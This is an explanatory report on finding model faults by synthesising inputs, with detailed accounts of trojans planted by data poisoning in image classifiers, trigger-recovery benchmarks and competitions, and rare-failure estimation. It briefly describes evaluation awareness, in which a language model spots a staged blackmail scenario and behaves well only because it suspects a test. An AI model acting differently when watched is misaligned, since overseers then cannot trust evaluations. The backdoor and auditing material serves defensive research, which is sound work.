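# Searching for AI failures outside the available data: synthesised inputs, real data and whether the findings transfer

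## Why look for failures outside the available data

Feature synthesis is a way of finding faults in a machine-learning model by constructing inputs, usually with an optimisation algorithm, instead of collecting them from the world. Researchers developed it mostly on image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, and later applied it to language models. A constructed input can trigger a fault that no example anyone has collected would trigger. However, the failure may have no counterpart among natural inputs, meaning inputs that arose in the world and were not built to test a model.

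Developers usually evaluate a model with a test set, a collection of examples with known right answers that they kept out of training. What the test set measures depends on where its examples came from. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. The inputs that users send after release come from the deployment distribution, which may or may not resemble the distribution that the training examples came from. If the test examples are drawn at random from some distribution, the share the model gets wrong estimates its error rate on that distribution, and the estimate improves as the test set grows. A test set is therefore a very good way to predict how a model will do on more inputs from the same distribution.

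In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that test sets can miss failures on off-distribution inputs (here, inputs unlike those in the data) and can reinforce a dataset's biases. One classifier mistook tandem bicycles for tricycles when they pasted a young child into the picture, which they attributed to dataset bias. Test photographs gathered in the same way as the training data would contain the same association between children and tricycles, so a classifier that relies on it may even score better.

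An example can also be missing from a test set because it is rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a model that gives only safe responses during a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests. This can happen even if the kinds of input stay the same, because the beta test had too few inputs to include one that triggers the failure.

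### Explaining given examples and building new ones

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network responds to, such as a fork in an image or a topic in a text. Much of interpretability research is about working out which features a network responds to and where in the activations the response appears. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), found that the motives for this research are diverse and occasionally conflict. This report focuses on one of them, finding faults.

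Most interpretability tools start from an example. Feature attribution, also called saliency, scores each part of a single input by its influence on the model's decision. For a photograph, the scores form a sort of heat map. Occlusion, an old and simple version, covers part of the picture, reruns the classifier and records how far its confidence drops.

Other tools analyse the activations that an example produces. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Its training pushes nearly all the entries in the longer list to zero for any given input. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that one latent will correspond to one feature that a person could name, whereas a single raw activation often responds to several unrelated things. An investigator can run a conversation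 through a language model and its SAE to see which few latents were active, but needs to have a conversation to start with.

Feature synthesis works in the opposite direction. The investigator first picks a target, which may be an output (the class "cicada", say) or some activation inside the network. For images, the algorithm then starts from random noise, or from the settings of an image-generating network, and computes the gradient: how much each small change to the input would raise the target. It makes the changes that help, and repeats. Left to itself this procedure tends to produce something like television static, so the objective usually contains a second term,

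maximise a(x) − λ·r(x),

where a(x) is the target's value on the input x, r(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The choice of r matters a good deal. It amounts to a guess about what realistic inputs look like, and Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods together because each one builds in a different guess.

### The argument for tools that need no dataset

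Casper and colleagues argue that tools that depend on a dataset can characterise a model's behaviour only on features present in that dataset. They add that many failures in deployment come from features absent from it, so some of the tools for finding failures must work without the dataset.

The premise that dataset-based tools can find only the faults their data triggers seems almost true by definition. For example, suppose somebody has trained a classifier to answer "cicada" whenever a fork is in view. (Researchers call such a fault a trojan, and the fork its trigger.) An investigator whose photographs contain no forks can run an attribution tool on every one of them and learn nothing about the fault.

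Even so, the premise is a little too strong, because people can reason from a tool's description of the data to cases outside it. If an attribution map shows that a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on, an investigator can predict that it may fail on a cow on a beach without having a photograph of one. In the blog post *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, Casper (2023) doubts that such reasoning goes very far off distribution, though he names one case in which attribution taught people something new. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) used attributions on the words of a text to help people alter it, step by step, until a language classifier failed. The method took a lot of human effort and searched only near texts the investigators already had.

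Casper and colleagues claim that many deployment failures come from features absent from the available data, but they do not quantify "many". They cite work on deliberate attacks and on unusual natural photographs that classifiers get wrong. They also observe that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs, and they blame this partly on the tools' dependence on datasets. The observation fits their argument but does not establish it, because weak tools would also find few new bugs. Their own experiments suggest that weakness is at least part of the reason. Most of the attribution tools they tried struggled to beat a trivial edge detector, even on images that contained the trigger for a planted fault.

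The conclusion is modest because it covers only "some tools", and it is hard to reject if one accepts the premises. It does not establish that feature synthesis is the right tool. Synthesis would also have to find the absent features that matter, and it might instead find oddities that no user will ever send. Several of the "dataset-free" methods still rely on ordinary photographs, either by pasting a synthesised patch into them or by using an image generator trained on them. They are dataset-free only in the sense that they don't need data containing the feature that triggers the failure.

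Casper and colleagues concede that synthesised features "are not real inputs" and that this limits realism, but reply that the same property allows a search for failures outside the available data. Elsewhere in the article, they criticise machine-generated features more strongly. They say that people often find these features difficult to describe, and that even a recognisable one may affect the network through a pattern people do not notice. They add that real-world failures often come from atypical natural features or unusual combinations of them.

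Maya Krishnan's "Against interpretability" (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2020) raises a different objection. As Casper and colleagues report it, someone who already has a dataset may learn at least as much by looking directly at how the model handles the data as by applying an interpretability tool to it. Casper and colleagues don't dispute this, and take it as a reason to look for the value of interpretability in behaviour on inputs that the data do not cover. Casper makes the same complaint about attribution in his blog post and says he knows of no study that compares attribution with plain inspection of examples. The paper he wrote with colleagues does cite one, by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which includes a task on which attribution did worse.

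*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing Krishnan's point directly in language models. Its automated pipeline samples 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes the frequency of the behaviour. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names. The researchers used these measurements to score other agents, which predicted from the original transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some of these agents could also query a tool that reads the model's activations: an SAE, a network that puts activations into words, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents that only read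 the transcript, across two target models and three families of predicting model.

Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours were simple, and that anyone able to sample from the model could have settled each question by running the edited prompt. People usually turn to activation-reading tools when no such check is available. With those reservations, the result favours Krishnan where the tool examines an example that the investigator can also read, but it does not address feature synthesis. If anything, the study's design mildly supports building inputs, because its trustworthy information came from making small edits to given prompts and observing the model's responses.

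However, Krishnan's point can be taken further than Casper and colleagues take it. If looking at data works better than applying tools to it, then perhaps the remedy for a dataset that lacks the failure is a larger dataset. A company with millions of logged conversations could search those, so the choice between synthesising inputs and searching real data depends partly on how rare the failures are.

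### Failure rates and failure search

Some notation makes the trade-off exact. Let p(x) be the probability that the input x occurs in deployment, and let f(x) be the probability that the model fails when it does. The second quantity can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, since many models choose their outputs partly at random. The failure rate in deployment is then

R = Σ p(x) f(x),

summed over all possible inputs x. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define essentially this quantity for a simulated car and a simulated walking body, where x is the starting situation and a failure is a crash or a fall. They separate two tasks that are easy to run together. Risk estimation asks for R. Failure search asks only for some input on which the system fails, as quickly as possible, and they show that the fastest possible search tries the x with the highest f(x) over and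 over. How common that x is plays no part in the rule.

Feature synthesis searches for failures by optimising inputs towards high f(x). Finding a failure this way gives no information about p(x), the probability of that input in deployment. In a random sample from deployment, the share of failures is an unbiased estimate of R, the overall failure rate. But the sample will hardly ever include inputs with small p(x), even if the model reliably fails on them.

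This table uses invented numbers for an assistant that answers customers' questions for a shop. Each row groups many inputs together, so p is the share of requests of that kind and f is the average chance of failure on them.

| Kind of request (invented) | p | f | p × f | Failures expected in 10,000 random requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.989999 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 1 |
| Question mixing two languages | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 2 |
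| Question quoting an obsolete product code | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.0000009 | 0.009 |
| String of symbols found by optimisation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

R comes to about 0.0003, or three failures in 10,000 requests. A random sample of 10,000 would give a rough estimate of R and would probably reveal the mixed-language questions, but it would have only about a 1% chance of containing an obsolete product code. Synthesis would probably return the string of symbols, which always makes the assistant fail but which no customer types. With luck or a good penalty term, it might also find the product codes, which the sample would almost certainly miss. But the investigator could not tell from synthesis alone which of these two discoveries mattered.

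A failure that adds very little to R can still matter. At ten million requests a day, the product codes would cause nine failures daily. p(x) can also change. If a popular website printed an obsolete code and one request in a hundred came to quote it, R would rise to about 0.0093, roughly thirty times its former value, with no change in the model. The zero in the last row of the table could also rise if someone published the string. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give such shifts in the inputs as a reason to care about rare failures, especially when someone causes the shift on purpose, as people do when they write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

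Search and estimation can work together. The standard device is importance sampling: draw inputs from some other distribution q(x) that favours likely failures, and multiply each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for having favoured it. The sum is unchanged, because

R = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x),

provided that q(x) is never zero where p(x) f(x) is positive. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor of f(x) on earlier, clumsier versions of the same system and used it both for estimation and for search. Random testing of the walking body needed a median of 110,000 trials to find a fall; the guided search needed 33. It is worth noticing that their search drew candidate starting positions from the natural distribution and only then chose the most dangerous-looking one. Every failure it found was one that could really occur. An optimiser that builds inputs from nothing gives up that guarantee.

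But importance sampling requires p(x), the probability of each input. In a simulator, the programmers specified it. Wu and Hilton could also specify it, because they studied small language models on artificial distributions such as random strings of hexadecimal characters. They estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Nobody can specify the probability of every message that the public might send to a chatbot. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct a distribution instead in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They draw random numbers, use a second language model to convert them into prompts, and estimate how often a target model produces, for instance, an extremely long response. This can take as few as 200 queries. But they warn that the results are "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs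 in deployment, and the estimates vary substantially with the starting distribution.

Jones and colleagues instead measure f(x) for a sample of queries, without writing down p(x), and look at the largest values, which grow predictably as the number of queries increases. They use this trend to forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The forecast holds only for more queries of the same sort, so it would not cover the website that prints the product code.

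### What an artificial input costs

The price of using an artificial input, its realism cost, has three parts, and they call for different evidence.

A synthesised input may never occur in practice. For example, a patch of swirling colours can make a classifier report an albatross wherever it is pasted, yet look like nothing a camera will ever record. In the notation above, f(x) is high and p(x) is zero. This drawback is smaller where there are attackers, because they can make the input occur.

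The model may also process a synthesised input by a different internal route from the one it uses for real data. Suppose a classifier labels a synthesised image "dog", and the image looks to people like fur. The label may come from a faint, fine-grained pattern that people overlook and that photographs of fur lack. Casper and colleagues call such patterns "hidden motifs" and hold that only more testing can rule them out. If a hidden motif is responsible, the classifier has still failed on this image, but it is wrong to conclude that fur caused the failure. Furry things in photographs will not cause trouble, and retraining the classifier on more of them will not fix anything.

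Finally, the model may recognise a test. Suppose investigators tell a language model that it works for a company and put an email in its inbox that makes blackmail suspiciously easy. The model may notice that the scenario looks staged and behave well, although it would have behaved differently with a real inbox. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Unlike the other problems with unrealistic inputs, it can hide failures as well as create them, because the model's output f(x) now depends on whether the model takes x for a test. This concern applies to language models; the distinction would not obviously affect an image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand classes.

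Investigators need real data to learn whether a kind of input occurs. After finding a failure with synthetic inputs, they can look for photographs or logged conversations that share the suspected feature and check whether the model fails on those too. To find out whether synthetic and natural inputs take the same internal routes through a model, researchers compare the activations they produce, and test whether people who have studied synthetic images can predict a network's response to natural ones. Studies of test recognition examine whether a judge or the model itself can tell artificial transcripts from real ones, and whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. If a failure reappears on natural inputs, this resolves the doubts about both occurrence and internal routes. Otherwise, investigators still do not know which of the two explains the result.

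Experiments with planted faults don't directly address any of the three. The experimenters choose the trigger and know that it works, so they learn whether a synthesis tool can lead a person to a fault that is certainly there. This is a more basic question, but if a tool failed this test, there would be little reason to worry about realism.

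## Experiments with faults planted in image classifiers

Experimenters who plant a fault in a classifier know what a successful search should find, so they can score a search tool. When nobody knows what is wrong with a model, an investigator can confirm a discovery but cannot count the faults that the search missed. For example, if a synthesised image resembles a fork, the investigator can check whether the classifier fails on photographs of forks. If the image resembles nothing in particular, the investigator cannot tell whether the tool missed a fault or there was none to find.

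Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50, a widely used classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures. They used data poisoning. They mislabelled a small share of the training images, in most cases after altering the picture too, and trained the network on the whole collection for two more passes.

A patch trojan responds to a small picture, such as a smiley face, pasted anywhere in the photograph and covering about 8% of it. A style trojan responds to the texture of the whole image. To plant one, the experimenters used a style-transfer algorithm, which redraws a photograph so that it seems to be made of a material such as jellybeans or wood. For the natural-object trojans, they did not alter the photographs. They used an object detector to find training photographs that contained a fork, and relabelled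 them as cicadas.

| Type | Trigger and planted answer | Share of images altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | jaguar → vizsla (a dog); elephant skin → ice cream; piggy bank in jellybean style → ruler; ladle in wood-grain style → capuchin monkey | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
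| Natural object | fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; donut → spoonbill | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

The success rate is how often the trigger produced the planted answer on images outside the training set. Half of the patch and style trojans work only on photographs of one class. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet as an orangutan but has no effect on a teapot, because the experimenters also pasted the star into other pictures and left their labels correct. They included these trojans because some real failures come from a combination of features. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

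The experimenters know for certain which training images they changed, but not exactly what the network learned from them. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network would not simply learn to react to sharp edges, but they could not take a similar precaution with forks. If photographs of forks tend to show plates as well, the network may have come to associate laid tables in general with cicadas. A tool that produced a picture of a laid table would then have shown the fault accurately, but it would get credit only if the picture made people think of a fork.

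### Attribution tools on images that contain the trigger

Before turning to synthesis, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution tools on images that already contained the trigger, which a real investigator would not have. They pasted trojan patches into 100 photographs and ran each tool on the ResNet50 and on a VGG19, an older classifier with the same patch trojans. Each tool's score was the correlation between its attribution map and a map that had 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 everywhere else. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in a picture and uses no information about the network.

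Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other tools beat it by modest margins on average. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time, which suits a compact trigger, but Casper and colleagues warn that it works poorly for very small features, very large ones, and sets of features.

This way of scoring can underrate attribution tools. If the network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, an accurate map would highlight only those, and its correlation with the full patch would be low. The edge detector, by contrast, gets some credit whenever a busy patch lies on a plain background. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools, but they tested the two kinds differently, scoring attribution by correlation and synthesis by a survey of people.

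Other experiments on attribution gave conflicting results. Lin, Lee and Celik, in *What Do You See?* (2020), ran seven attribution methods on 36 trojaned ImageNet classifiers with triggers that varied in colour, shape, texture, location and size. Most of the methods failed to locate the triggers, according to Denain and Steinhardt's summary in *Auditing Visualizations* (2022). In their own test, Denain and Steinhardt found that attribution picked out triggered images almost perfectly. That test, described later in this section, allowed a comparison with normal networks, which matters a great deal.

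### How the synthesis methods build an image

Synthesis tools have to work without any picture of the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and added two of their own. For each trojan, they gave each method the target class, generated 100 images with the method, and kept the 10 that scored best on its objective.

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and takes gradient steps to increase the activation of one neuron, such as the output for "cicada". Before each step, the algorithm also shifts or distorts the image slightly at random so that the result does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

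The algorithm can represent the picture in forms other than pixels. In the Fourier version, it adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies, which add up to an image. In the CPPN version, it adjusts a small network that computes a colour for every position and tends to produce smooth shapes. Casper and colleagues tried both versions on the output neuron and on neurons just below the output. To choose those lower neurons, they doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary photographs and took the ten for which this most increased the target class's output.

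An adversarial patch is an image optimised to work when someone pastes it over other pictures. The algorithm starts with a random patch δ, pastes it into many photographs at random places and with random distortions, and measures how strongly the classifier then favours the target class c. It changes δ to raise the average, and repeats with new photographs. In essence it solves

maximise E[log P(c | s, δ)] − λ·TV(δ),

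where P(c | s, δ) is the probability the classifier gives to c for photograph s with the patch in it, and E is the average over photographs, positions and distortions. TV(δ), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises a speckled patch. TABOR, a method from security research, also searches for a pattern that triggers the target class, with penalties on the pattern's size and strength. Its inventors used it to recover triggers of a few pixels and found larger ones difficult.

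Robust feature-level adversaries keep the pasting but change what the algorithm may draw. They start from an image generator, a network that has learned from photographs to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. Instead of changing pixels, the algorithm changes the generator's internal activations, so that

δ = G(h + ε),

where h stands for the activations, ε for the change to them, and G for the rest of the generator, which turns them into a picture. It adjusts ε until the resulting patch fools the classifier across many backgrounds. One of the two new methods, RFLA-Gen, retrains the generator instead, so that every picture it produces is a candidate patch. The other, SNAFUE, swaps the synthesised patches for similar natural photographs.

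All these methods maximise nearly the same thing, and differ mainly in which images they make easy to reach. A penalty such as TV(δ) discourages some images, while a generator practically rules out images unlike those it was trained to produce. This restriction helps greatly when the trigger is an apple, because the search avoids the many speckled patterns that would also raise the score, but the search cannot find a trigger that the generator cannot produce.

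### What people recognised

To test whether the images were useful, Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose which of eight options the images resembled, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage who chose the correct trigger. The column for each type of trojan averages the published results for the four trojans of that type.

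| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, inner neurons | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, output neuron | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, inner neurons | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, output neuron | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
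| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen (new) | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE (new) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Participants chose correctly less than 50% of the time on average with each individual method, and at chance level with the Fourier images. Results varied widely between trojans, however. All 100 participants who saw RFLA-Gen's images for the sandwich trojan chose correctly, but only 1 in 100 did so for the fork. With the adversarial patch method, 90% chose correctly for the fork, but only between 1% and 6% did so for the apple, the sandwich and the donut.

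The results roughly match the kinds of image each method tends to produce. The three methods that rely on an image generator did best on objects that people photograph. CPPN images of the output neuron did best on the smiley, with 97%, and also did well on the green star, both simple shapes that a smooth image can show. But two methods built around the same sort of generator got 98% and 1% on the fork, a difference that their descriptions gave no reason to expect. Casper and colleagues say that it is hard to predict which method will succeed on which trojan.

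No method worked on the style trojans. Patches occupy one region while a style affects the entire picture, but this does not fully explain the failure. Feature visualisation fills the entire picture, and Casper and colleagues let TABOR do so for these trojans. The highest single figure for a style trojan, 45% for TABOR on jellybeans, is probably an accident. The TABOR images looked like random noise, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like the correct option than like the alternatives. Forced choice can also push results far below chance. None of the 100 participants recognised the jellybeans from RFLA-Gen's images, which would happen only about once in 600,000 surveys if people were guessing at random, so the images evidently led people to a wrong answer.

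Neurons inside the network were a worse target than its output. Casper and colleagues suggest that one neuron shows only part of a feature, because a network usually represents a feature by a pattern across several neurons. They also suggest that the images for many neurons are a distraction, because those neurons contribute to the class but have nothing to do with the trojan.

The combined survey scored 49%, two points more than the best single method, which is not a statistically significant difference. The detailed results give some support to the advice to use several tools together. Participants would have been right about 72% of the time if they had seen only the best method's images for each trojan, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the best methods were chosen after the results were known. In practice, nobody knows in advance which method to trust, and people who see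 all the images also see the misleading ones. For the strawberry patch, 69% answered correctly from RFLA-Gen's images alone, and 35% when they saw the images from all nine methods. Investigators who use several tools therefore need a way to decide which one to believe. With a real fault, they could test each suggested trigger on the network, a step that the survey left out.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption or another picture. On the same questions, its average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21% for any method, so they advise using people for the time being.

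### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries to a follow-up competition, which invited others to beat the 49% reported with the benchmark. Yun and colleagues came first and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

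All four faced a problem that the earlier methods handled poorly. The image that most strongly activates the "cicada" output is presumably a picture of a cicada, and the fork has only a minor influence on that output. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation, found that maximising the class score brought out the class's strong natural features and obscured the trojans. They changed the objective and rewarded variety among the images, but the natural features still dominated.

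Moore and colleagues tackled the problem by penalising any movement towards the typical appearance of the target class while their method, FEUD, optimises a patch, as Moore and Shriver explain in the documentation of their code. A second model then describes the rough patch in words, and a third redraws it from the patch and the description. FEUD produced the most realistic set of images in the competition. However, if the description is wrong, the last step will produce a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

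TextCAVs does not synthesise images at all. Nicolson, who entered it, took a list of words for possible triggers and trained a converter that turns each word into a direction v in the network's activations. The network's sensitivity to the word, for class c, is the dot product

S = ∇f(c) · v,

where ∇f(c) says how the score for c changes with each activation. A large S means that a small step towards "carrot" would make the network more inclined to answer "drum". Nicolson computed S for the trojaned network and for an ordinary ImageNet network, and listed the words with the largest difference. The method needs no photographs of carrots, although for a later experiment with an ordinary ResNet-50, *TextCAVs* (2024) describes training the converter on 20% of ImageNet. It does need somebody, or some language model, to have put "carrot" on the list.

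A second challenge in the competition was closer to a real investigation. The network contained four more natural-object trojans, whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find them and had no list of options to choose from.

| Secret trigger and planted answer | Success rate | Nguyen (SNAFUE) | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
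| Spoon → lawn mower | 24% | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Carrot → drum | 32% | barrel | correct | basket | correct | correct |
| Chair → coho salmon | 18% | white dog | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Potted plant → punching bag | 40% | boxing gloves | Christmas tree | correct | correct | correct |

Some of the wrong guesses seem to be ordinary associations of the class rather than the planted one. Barrels look like drums, for example, and boxing gloves are used with punching bags.

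The two entries that found all four triggers also shared an advantage, because both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Yun and colleagues looked at differences in which classes the two networks confuse, and Nicolson subtracted the clean network's sensitivities from the trojaned network's. The rules allowed this, but an auditor usually has no otherwise identical model without the fault. If a classifier learned from its ordinary training photographs to associate grass with cows, another classifier trained on the same photographs would probably have learned this too, and the subtraction would cancel the association the auditor was looking for. The penalty against resembling the target class may also work less well on faults that a network picks up by itself. It works here because the organisers paired triggers and answers at random, whereas those faults often involve things that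 look alike or appear together.

Casper and colleagues conclude that, across the benchmark and the competition, several methods have helped people to rediscover all the patch and natural-object trojans, while style trojans "remain elusive". They leave open whether the tools are at fault or whether survey participants simply cannot recognise a style from such images.

Most other contests have set different problems. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 competition in which entrants had to identify triggers hidden in models that forecast several quantities over time. It also covers earlier contests, including TrojAI, a series of 27 tasks on detecting and mitigating trojans in 18 types of model, which the American standards institute NIST ran from 2020 to 2024. Entrants in a 2023 contest had to devise methods of repairing poisoned image classifiers. A program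 can detect or repair a trojan without anyone learning what the trigger looks like, so success at either would not show that a tool can explain a fault to a person.

### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt used no human participants and planted a wider range of faults. They compared 12 normal ResNet-50 networks, identical except for the random numbers used in training, with 24 anomalous ones. Six of these had trojans. Four had trained on images with the class number printed in the corner of some or all of them, which can lead a network to rely on the number and ignore the picture. Three had each trained without any photographs of one class, such as backpacks, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces. The other ten had been trained in ways that change a network's behaviour on nearly every image.

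The experiments covered four attribution methods and one synthesis method, Caricatures. To make a caricature, the algorithm records the activations that a real photograph produces in a layer, then optimises a new image to produce similar ones. The caricature therefore shows roughly what information about the photograph the layer represents.

For every photograph, Denain and Steinhardt computed an anomaly score,

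A = (average distance from the suspect network's picture to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance among the normal networks' pictures),

using a measure of distance that agrees well with human judgements of similarity. They counted a network as detected if its average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal network. A thirteenth normal network would pass this test by luck about one time in thirteen.

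All five methods detected nearly all of the ten networks with pervasive changes. They did much less well on the others:

| Method | Trojans (6 networks) | Printed class number (4) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 67% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
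| Caricatures | 100% | 25% | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures, a synthesis method, detected all six trojaned networks from ordinary photographs that did not contain the trigger. This qualifies the claim that methods tied to a dataset can reveal nothing about a trojan whose trigger the dataset lacks. They can sometimes reveal that a network is abnormal, but they do not identify the trigger.

A second test checked whether the anomaly score was higher on the images where the network misbehaves. Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 such images with 40 normal ones and calculated how often a random abnormal image outscored a random normal one, where 50% is chance. For trojans, the attribution methods scored between 94% and 100%. This is compatible with the poor results that Casper and colleagues had with attribution, because here a method's map only has to differ from the maps of 12 clean networks and need not trace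 the outline of the trigger. For a missing class, only 2 of 33 results exceeded 70%, the threshold that Denain and Steinhardt set for acceptable performance.

They designed both tests to be easy. Real models differ from one another in much more than their random numbers, and half of the trojans involved poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, compared with a small fraction of 1% for each trojan in the benchmark of Casper and colleagues. Even so, every method missed the faults caused by leaving something out of the training set. These faults are probably more like the ones developers produce by accident than trojans are.

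### From planted faults to real ones

Casper and colleagues concede that finding trojans may be much easier than real debugging, because poisoning tends to create an unusually strong association between the trigger and the answer. But the strength of that association does not seem to explain which trojans were easiest to find. Natural-object triggers worked only 31% to 43% of the time, against 82% to 100% for the others, yet people recognised them most often. With all the images together, they recognised 81% of natural-object triggers, compared with 58% of patches and 8% of styles. One of the secret trojans used a chair, the weakest of all 16 triggers at 18%, and four of the five entrants found it.

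So within this range, the strength of the association seems to have mattered less than whether a method could draw the trigger and whether people could name it. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose among words for the natural objects and among pictures for the patches and styles. The success rates may also understate what the network learned. A photograph containing a fork also contains its main subject, which competes for the label, and the fork may be small or half hidden. A patch showing only a fork could have a stronger effect. Natural-object trojans are still the best evidence here about real faults, because the experimenters planted them by changing only the labels, and networks learn ordinary associations from labelled photographs in much the same way.

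The choice of triggers is a more serious limitation. Casper and colleagues selected objects that the general public would easily recognise, which is reasonable for a test of tools meant to inform people. A real fault might depend on something harder to name, such as a certain quality of light or several weak cues together. The results for style trojans suggest that the tools would help little with such a fault, even if the association were very strong.

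The survey also listed the correct answer among its eight options. A person who sees a vague reddish blob may well choose "apple" from such a list without recognising an apple in the image. Casper and colleagues made guessing harder by picking alternatives with similar colours or meanings, but they acknowledge that multiple choice can make a failed method look successful. The secret trojans partly address this problem, since entrants named "chair" and "carrot" without a list. However, those entrants were specialists who knew that a single everyday object caused each wrong answer.

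They also knew which answers were wrong, as did everyone who ran a synthesis method on the benchmark. In an actual audit, no one tells the auditor that the cicada output is faulty. An auditor who generated ten images for each of the 1,000 classes would have 10,000 images from a single method, and only 16 classes in this network had a trojan. For trojans that work on only one class, the experimenters pasted their patches into photographs of that class. An auditor who had to try every pair of classes would face about a million combinations. The benchmark therefore tests methods at the last stage of an investigation, when someone already suspects a particular output and wants to know its cause.

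Denain and Steinhardt argue that failing a test this easy is strong evidence against a method, though passing it proves little. Casper and colleagues are more cautious about their own benchmark and say it is unclear how much a failure should count against a tool. Both positions are defensible because the tests differ. Telling a network with a missing class from 12 normal ones, with all 12 available for comparison, is simpler than any audit. In the survey, participants may be unable to name a method's images even though the images carry information that a specialist could extract or confirm by experiment. Prototype Generation, for example, came last of the four in the survey but led its inventors to three of the four secret triggers.

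## Whether synthetic images show how a network treats natural ones

People in the trojan survey had to say what a synthesised image looked like. Investigators usually want to know what the network would do with a photograph. The survey didn't cover that question, but other experimenters have put it to people.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants had to predict the behaviour of single units in Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier. A unit here is one internal detector, which the network applies at every position in the picture. The synthetic images came from the Fourier version of feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017.

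Borowski and colleagues showed participants reference images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic or ImageNet photographs, with the photographs included only as a baseline. Participants did well with the synthetic images but clearly better with the photographs. On the trials they got right, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that looked especially easy to interpret were not significantly easier.

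Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task on the same network. Dog eyes nearly always appear in photographs with dog faces, so photographs may not reveal which one a unit responds to. Advocates of synthetic images had claimed that optimising an image isolates the feature that causes the response. To test this, the researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, and covered a different part of each with a plain square. One square lowered the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responds to eyes should pick the copy with the eyes uncovered.

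Five groups of 50 online participants saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred except at the important patch, or no reference images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both tasks.

| Experiment | Reference images | No references | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | nine strong, nine weak | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
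| Borowski and colleagues, 23 people | nine strong, nine weak | – | 72% | 91% |
| The same 23 people | one strong | – | 64% | 73% |
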